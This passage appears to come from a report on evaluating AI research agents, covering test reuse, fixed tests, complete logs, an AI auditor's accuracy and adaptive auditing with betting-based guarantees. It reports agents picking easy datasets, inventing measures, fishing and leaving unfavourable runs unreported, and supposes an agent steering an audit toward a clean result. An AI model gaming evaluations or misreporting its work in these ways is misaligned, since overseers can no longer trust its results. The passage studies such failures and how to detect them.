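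In one task, agents chose which mathematics examples a model should train on. During the search, they saw results on the 30 problems of a 2024 contest. The model solved 17 of these within 32 attempts when trained on the agents' chosen data, compared with 13 when trained on randomly chosen data. On the 2025 contest, which the agents hadn't seen, the number rose from 10 to 14, so the gain carried over. The average gain over four unseen tests was 5.9 percentage points.

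Other gains carried over less well to unseen tests. When agents designed the training rewards and explored several directions in parallel, the score they could see rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, while the score on one unseen test fell from 46.8% to 42.0%, though the average over all four unseen tests still rose. Ding and colleagues also found that later improvements during a search didn't always help on unseen data. An evaluator with only the visible scores couldn't have told which gains carried over.

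Private test data becomes less reliable as an agent reuses it. If an agent uses a held-out score to guide its next attempt, Ding and colleagues treat that score as part of the search and require new held-out data. An evaluator who splits 1,000 private questions into five fresh tests has 200 for each, which raises the typical random error on a 70% score from 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Writing more questions costs money, and someone other than the agent has to keep them private.

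### Fixed tests and complete logs

Deciding the datasets, measures and number of runs in advance would have prevented most of what Luo and colleagues observed. An agent can't pick easy datasets or invent its own measure if the evaluator has already chosen both. But the plan may prove poor, and an agent bound to it can't switch to a better test. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore freely and set only the final test in advance.

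Written instructions aren't enough to make an agent follow a plan. One of the two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified their papers. In the system built by Ding and colleagues, separate software checks each proposed experiment and blocks any that break the rules.

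Logs reveal problems that a fixed test doesn't prevent, such as runs that an agent tried but didn't report. Epoch's researchers found the fishing in the transcripts. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs help by asking an AI auditor to look for four kinds of fault in research projects, half of which had the fault being checked for.

| What the auditor could read | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
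|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was useful, but it would still raise many false alarms where faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, it would catch 78 and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so a person would have to check 348 projects. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may do better. The researchers planted some of the faults, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

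Complete logs take up storage and take time to read, and a company may not want outsiders to see its methods. The logs also have to come from the computing system rather than the agent, because an agent that chooses which runs to log can leave out the same runs it would leave out of the paper.

### Audits that adapt as they go

Fixed tests find only the failures their designers thought of. An auditor who follows up each suspicious answer can find others, which is why companies pay people to attack their models before release. But an auditor who keeps testing wherever the model does badly, and stops when the results look bad enough, will eventually make a sound model look faulty.

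Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by changing the claim under test. Suppose a company says that its customer-service chatbot answers at least 90% of questions correctly for every group that makes up 5% or more of its customers. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the company, as follows:

1. She picks any group she suspects, using everything she has seen so far.
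2. She draws a question at random from that group and marks the chatbot's answer.
3. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 3. A right one multiplies it by 7/9.
4. She repeats this for as long as she likes, and rejects the company's claim if she ever reaches $20.

These multipliers suit an auditor who suspects that the chatbot is right only 70% of the time in some group (30% ÷ 10% = 3, and 70% ÷ 90% = 7/9). If the company's claim is true, she can't expect to gain whichever group she chooses, because even at exactly 90% the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however she switches groups and whenever she stops. The confidence sequences described earlier are valid at any time for the same reason.

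Four wrong answers among the first nine are enough, because 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵ is about 23. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 observations, and generally did so much sooner than with tests planned in advance.

A fixed test can miss a weakness that this auditor finds. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time for most customers but only 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of them. Its overall rate is 93%, so it would probably pass a test of 100 random questions, about five of which would come from that group. If an adaptive auditor noticed two wrong answers among those five, it could keep drawing questions from the same group, and would typically need about a dozen more to reject the company's claim.

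But she couldn't report how often the chatbot fails, either overall or in that group, because she chose her tests to find failures. If the company wants that rate, it can draw a new random sample after the audit. With 200 questions from the weak group, the typical error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

Another limit is that the guarantee mainly protects a sound system from being wrongly reported as failing, but an auditor that searches too little will never report a failure. Zhou and colleagues add a second test for declaring that a system has passed. It starts from the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget. They prove that a pass shows the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. Otherwise, a pass shows only that this auditor's search didn't find one.

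So it matters a great deal who adapts the tests. A developer's own agent, rewarded for good results, could focus on the groups where it expects the chatbot to do well and report a clean audit without breaking any statistical rule. An outside auditor has less reason to do that, but needs access to the system, a way to draw real cases from each group, and experts to mark the answers.
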